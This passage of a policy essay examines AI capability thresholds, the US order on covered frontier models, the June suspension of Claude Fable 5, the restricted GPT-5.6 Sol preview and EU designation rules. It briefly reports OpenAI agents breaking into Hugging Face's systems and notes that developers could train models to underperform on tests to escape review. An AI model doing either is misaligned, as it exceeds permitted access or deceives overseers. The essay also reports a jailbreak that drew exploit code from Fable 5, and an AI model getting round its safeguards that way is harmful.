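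earlier pace = (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7

Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175, because five times the earlier pace would have added 30 points in 134 days. Misreading the chart by one or two points would not change this conclusion.

The calculation also shows that the thresholds are less equivalent than the derivation suggests. Progress at 2.7 times the earlier pace is faster than the doubled pace in Anthropic's test, although that test applies to a full year and requires that AI plausibly caused much of the increase. A company that progressed at three times its earlier pace for two years would gain 64 points more than normal, four times the amount used in the derivation, without crossing the fivefold threshold.

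The test does not show why progress sped up. A company might have bought more chips, or chosen training data that suit the tests in the index. Anterola and colleagues suggest looking at research-related test scores and spending on computing, but add that unusually rapid progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause. The test also detects acceleration only after it has happened, because a model's score depends on research done before that model existed. A company could delay the result further by postponing a release, unless outside auditors had access to its internal models.

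### False precision and comparability

The argument against common numbers is that they can hide how little anyone knows. A result of $67.9 billion looks far more precise than its inputs justify, and a company could adjust the assumptions until a planned release looked acceptable. If the result for a model were $1.3 billion, its developer could make it acceptable just by assuming that safeguards stopped another quarter of attackers. With a verbal threshold, it is at least obvious that someone has to use judgement.

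Rivals have little reason to trust a company's own judgement about a model it wants to release. In April 2026, two companies with comparable evidence about network attacks had different obligations because only one had a cyber threshold. Under a common test, they would have had the same obligations, even if the simulated network was only a rough guide to real attacks. Each company could also have seen that the other had to act, which reduces the pressure to copy a competitor's weaker standard.

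Comparability therefore requires less precision than estimating harm well. The companies would have to agree on the test, the conditions and the response, but not on how many phishing emails criminals will send next year. Estimates of harm are more useful earlier, when people are deciding which abilities to test and how strict the safeguards should be. A wide range may be enough for those decisions, such as the totals of $14 billion to $136 billion that Anterola and colleagues get for public access from low and high estimates of cybercrime.

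The researchers wanted a common minimum that every company would agree to, so they based their AI research threshold on the condition for a response that was hardest to meet. The least cautious policy therefore largely determined the result. Companies could set stricter thresholds for themselves, but if a government made the common minimum law, it might become the norm, much as navies built cruisers up to the treaty limit.

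The companies would also have to keep the test up to date. Mythos Preview already completed the simulated attack in most of its attempts, so the companies would soon need a harder test. Agreeing on it could take months, and any company close to the new threshold would have a reason to delay. Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body can require audits against a common threshold or penalise a company for ignoring it.

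## Capability thresholds set by governments without a public number

Governments can also set capability thresholds without publishing a number. In 2026, the United States chose to keep its threshold secret. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission apply a threshold that the law describes only in words. Both cases matter mainly for predictability, because developers cannot compare their models with a value they do not know.

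### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to determine the threshold at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

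The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, who must consult other officials. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the status of a particular model, or both. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take it to mean that the director designates individual models, and they add that the order leaves open which factors will count. The order also sets no limit on how often officials may move the threshold.

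By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could use it to ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to those partners, though press reports usually describe them as coming before public release. If a company planned to release a model to its partners on 1 April and to the public on 1 May, the government's access could begin on 2 March, 60 days before the public release.

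The order states that nothing in that section of it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute, existing or new, to create such a requirement lawfully. The statement applies only to that section, and agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company that thought the NSA director had misjudged its model could not base a lawsuit on the order.

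### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government used one of those other powers ten days later. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those it employed. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

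According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

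Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. Other sources support the basic account. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change at the end of June.

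Anthropic could hardly have predicted the suspension, because it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. The legal basis was also unusual. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the export regulations were an awkward fit for the directive. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have provided a category for model weights.

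### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of customers instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and received the officials' feedback.

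OpenAI assessed Sol as below the Critical level for cyberattacks set in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. A customer who had read OpenAI's policy would therefore not have expected the restriction.

The preview ended after 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had then approved a public launch on 9 July. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases. That is consistent with the order, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice, because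 its main competitor's best models were offline under a government directive when the request came.

Both companies then called for a common procedure. OpenAI said that government control over access should not become the long-term default and that it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic wanted a shared standard for testing and security, and rules that applied equally to all leading developers. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the White House sent a draft of the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July, and that the three companies jointly submitted edits.

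In these statements, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to know how their new models would be treated and wanted competitors' models to be treated the same way. Neither asked for a published test score. According to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), the Financial Times reported in early July that the planned standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could have access.

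### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the tests but not the framework. An official said that the government did not have to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

The next day officials presented the framework to selected companies. According to an Axios *Scoop* (2026) based on people briefed on the meetings, it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies share the review and asked for models as close to release as possible. While the government reviews a model, fewer of the developer's employees may use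 it, and the developer must keep detailed logs of who does.

The exclusion of open models is the only part of this definition that a developer can apply on its own. A company that publishes its model's weights knows it is outside the framework, which helps it plan. But a closed model could be covered while an open one with the same hacking ability is not, even though nobody can recall the open model's weights after release.

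The focus on nearly finished models can also leave out models that companies use only internally. Rosen and O'Brien's institute had advised the NSA to consider these models, because developers often use their most capable models internally long before release. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A September Axios *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models.

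Even the companies at the August meeting have trouble using the framework to plan. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text, so they rely on memory. One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they made one. Companies that were not invited know less, and some may therefore not volunteer for review, according to Semafor.

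Suppose a company loses $1 million for each day it delays a launch, and a suspension like that of Fable 5 would cost it $57 million, or $3 million a day for 19 days. It thinks that a 30-day government review would reduce the risk of a suspension from 20% to 5%:

expected saving = (20% − 5%) × $57 million ≈ $8.6 million

cost of the review = 30 × $1 million = $30 million

The company would not volunteer for the review. It would if the review ran alongside tests it was already doing and added no more than eight days. It would also volunteer if the government promised not to suspend reviewed models without new evidence and the company expected a suspension to cost much more. But the company has to guess the 5%, and Anthropic's experience gives it little reason to think that working with the government beforehand prevents a suspension.

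The framework remained unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unresolved issues including which models the framework covers and the sharing of models with foreign governments.

The White House did publish a separate document, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to safety policies, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum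 standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company knows it is covered because it signed, and can plan around these dates.

### Secrecy and discretion

The June cases are mainly evidence about officials' discretion. When officials acted against Fable 5, they still had several weeks to set the classified threshold, so a hidden number probably does not explain their decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the decision was not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold.

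Publishing a capability threshold in May would not have made the suspension predictable. The government was reacting to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a measure of the model's hacking ability does not show how easily users can bypass its filters. Anthropic pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that would score a jailbreak on four questions:

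- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an actual attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first question, since much weaker models could do the same. The government might have disagreed, but the two sides would have had a specific point to argue about. Such a scale would still leave officials discretion unless they also said how they would respond to each score.

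Officials cannot list every danger in advance, so some discretion is hard to avoid. A government that has just learned of a possible flaw in a model with hundreds of millions of users may reasonably act before it finishes checking. It can still explain its evidence to the company within days, set a date for a review and treat similar models alike. If other models could do the same things, as Anthropic found, suspending one company's models would have reduced the danger very little.

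The framework is better evidence about secrecy. Suppose the NSA designated every model that solved at least half the tasks on a fixed test, but kept the tasks and the pass mark secret. Officials would have no discretion. A company could plan fairly well if it received a binding answer within a week of asking, but less well if the answer took two months. The order sets no deadline for an answer.

In practice, the framework seems to be both secret and applied at officials' discretion. If the government published it, developers would learn how the review works, whom to contact and how the government protects their models. They still couldn't determine from the text whether a model is covered, as long as officials interpret "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" case by case.

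### Designation under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a capability threshold with public criteria but no overall number. Besides the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

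Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission has to consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of users. Only the criterion on reach comes with a number. The Act presumes a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Act gives no weights for combining the criteria and no pass mark for the tests.

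The European Commission says in its answers to developers' questions that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A developer that has trained a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP to operate computers unattended knows that the Commission could designate the model, but not how much autonomy would be enough. Published decisions could gradually clarify this, as court judgments do for legal standards. The Commission's answer on AI agents gives no example of a model that it has designated for its autonomy or tool use.

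The procedure gives a developer more protection than the American order does. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so competitors can see whom it has designated. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

| Threshold | Criteria | Who applies it | What a developer can know beforehand |
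|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Public number | The developer, which may contest the result | Whether its model is above the number |
| EU designation | Public list without weights or a pass mark | The Commission, subject to review by the courts | Which features matter, but not how much |
| US covered frontier model | Classified tests and an unpublished framework | The NSA director | Whatever officials choose to tell it |
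| Suspension of Fable 5 | None published | The Commerce Department, by letter | Almost nothing |

### Risk tiers and forecasts in the Code of Practice

A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets its own capability thresholds. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, it defines measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any its current models have reached. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability, but it must explain its assumptions.

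Suppose a company's next tier for cyberattacks begins at 60% on a set of hacking tasks. Its best model scores 36%, and scores have been rising by two points a month:

(60 − 36) ÷ 2 = 12 months

If better test software raised the current model's score to 48%, the forecast would fall to six months. A company would give the Commission a more useful warning by reporting a range of six to twelve months than by naming a single date. It could also use the forecast to decide when its safeguards must be ready.

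Each company defines the tiers used in its forecasts, so two companies with equally capable models could report very different dates. A company might also prefer a late date because an early one raises questions about its preparations. The Commission can check for this by comparing each forecast with what happened. Outsiders have less information, because companies give the Commission their full safety frameworks but need to publish only summaries, from which they may remove sensitive details.

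### Arguments for and against secrecy

Developers can train a model on a published test's tasks to raise its score, or train it to do badly on them to escape review. Keeping the tasks secret prevents both. Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder for developers to stop just below it, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

The government has a further reason to keep hacking tests secret. If a test measures whether a model can break into a certain kind of power plant, other states can infer that officials consider such plants vulnerable. Some tasks may include flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Publishing even the pass mark could reveal how strong an attack the government thinks it can withstand.

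But these reasons for secrecy apply mostly to the test tasks, and perhaps to the pass mark. They hardly apply to the length of the review, the deadline for an answer or the procedure for disputing a result. Similarly, schools keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus, the date and the rules for appeals.

Secrecy also works less well against experienced developers. Suppose a company has submitted three models, and officials designated the two that scored 55% and 70% on the company's own hacking test but not the one that scored 35%. If the NSA's test ranks models in roughly the same way, the company can infer that the line falls between 35% and 55% on its own test. A newcomer can't do this because it has no past decisions to compare. This gives some support to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), although established companies would also have more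 experience with a public procedure.

A developer also cannot check a secret result. A model close to the pass mark can end up on the wrong side of it by chance. If the test were public, the developer could repeat it with other tasks and show that the first result was unlucky. Because the test is classified, the developer has to persuade the NSA to repeat it, and the order gives developers no right to a second test or an appeal.

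The public knows even less, and could not tell if officials raised the threshold just before a favoured company released a model. Transformer notes that the administration's bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason for suspending Fable 5. Public criteria would have helped dispel that suspicion if it was unfounded. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling", according to Fortune (2026).

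Independent experts could check the tests without publishing them. Rosen and O'Brien point out that the order gives outside evaluators no apparent role, and they recommend giving qualified ones access. Evaluators with security clearances could confirm that the tests measure what officials claim and that officials apply the same threshold to every company. CAISI might have done some of this, since it has shared findings about models with the public, but Gizmodo reported in June that the White House had curbed its role.

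Secrecy probably does less harm to stability between rivals here than it would in a treaty. The American threshold triggers a review and does not limit what anyone may build, so China does not need to know its value to trust a limit. Allies have more reason to want the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that they would be left guessing how the policy works. A foreign bank or hospital cannot plan to use an American model if an order to cut off foreigners may come within days of the model's release.
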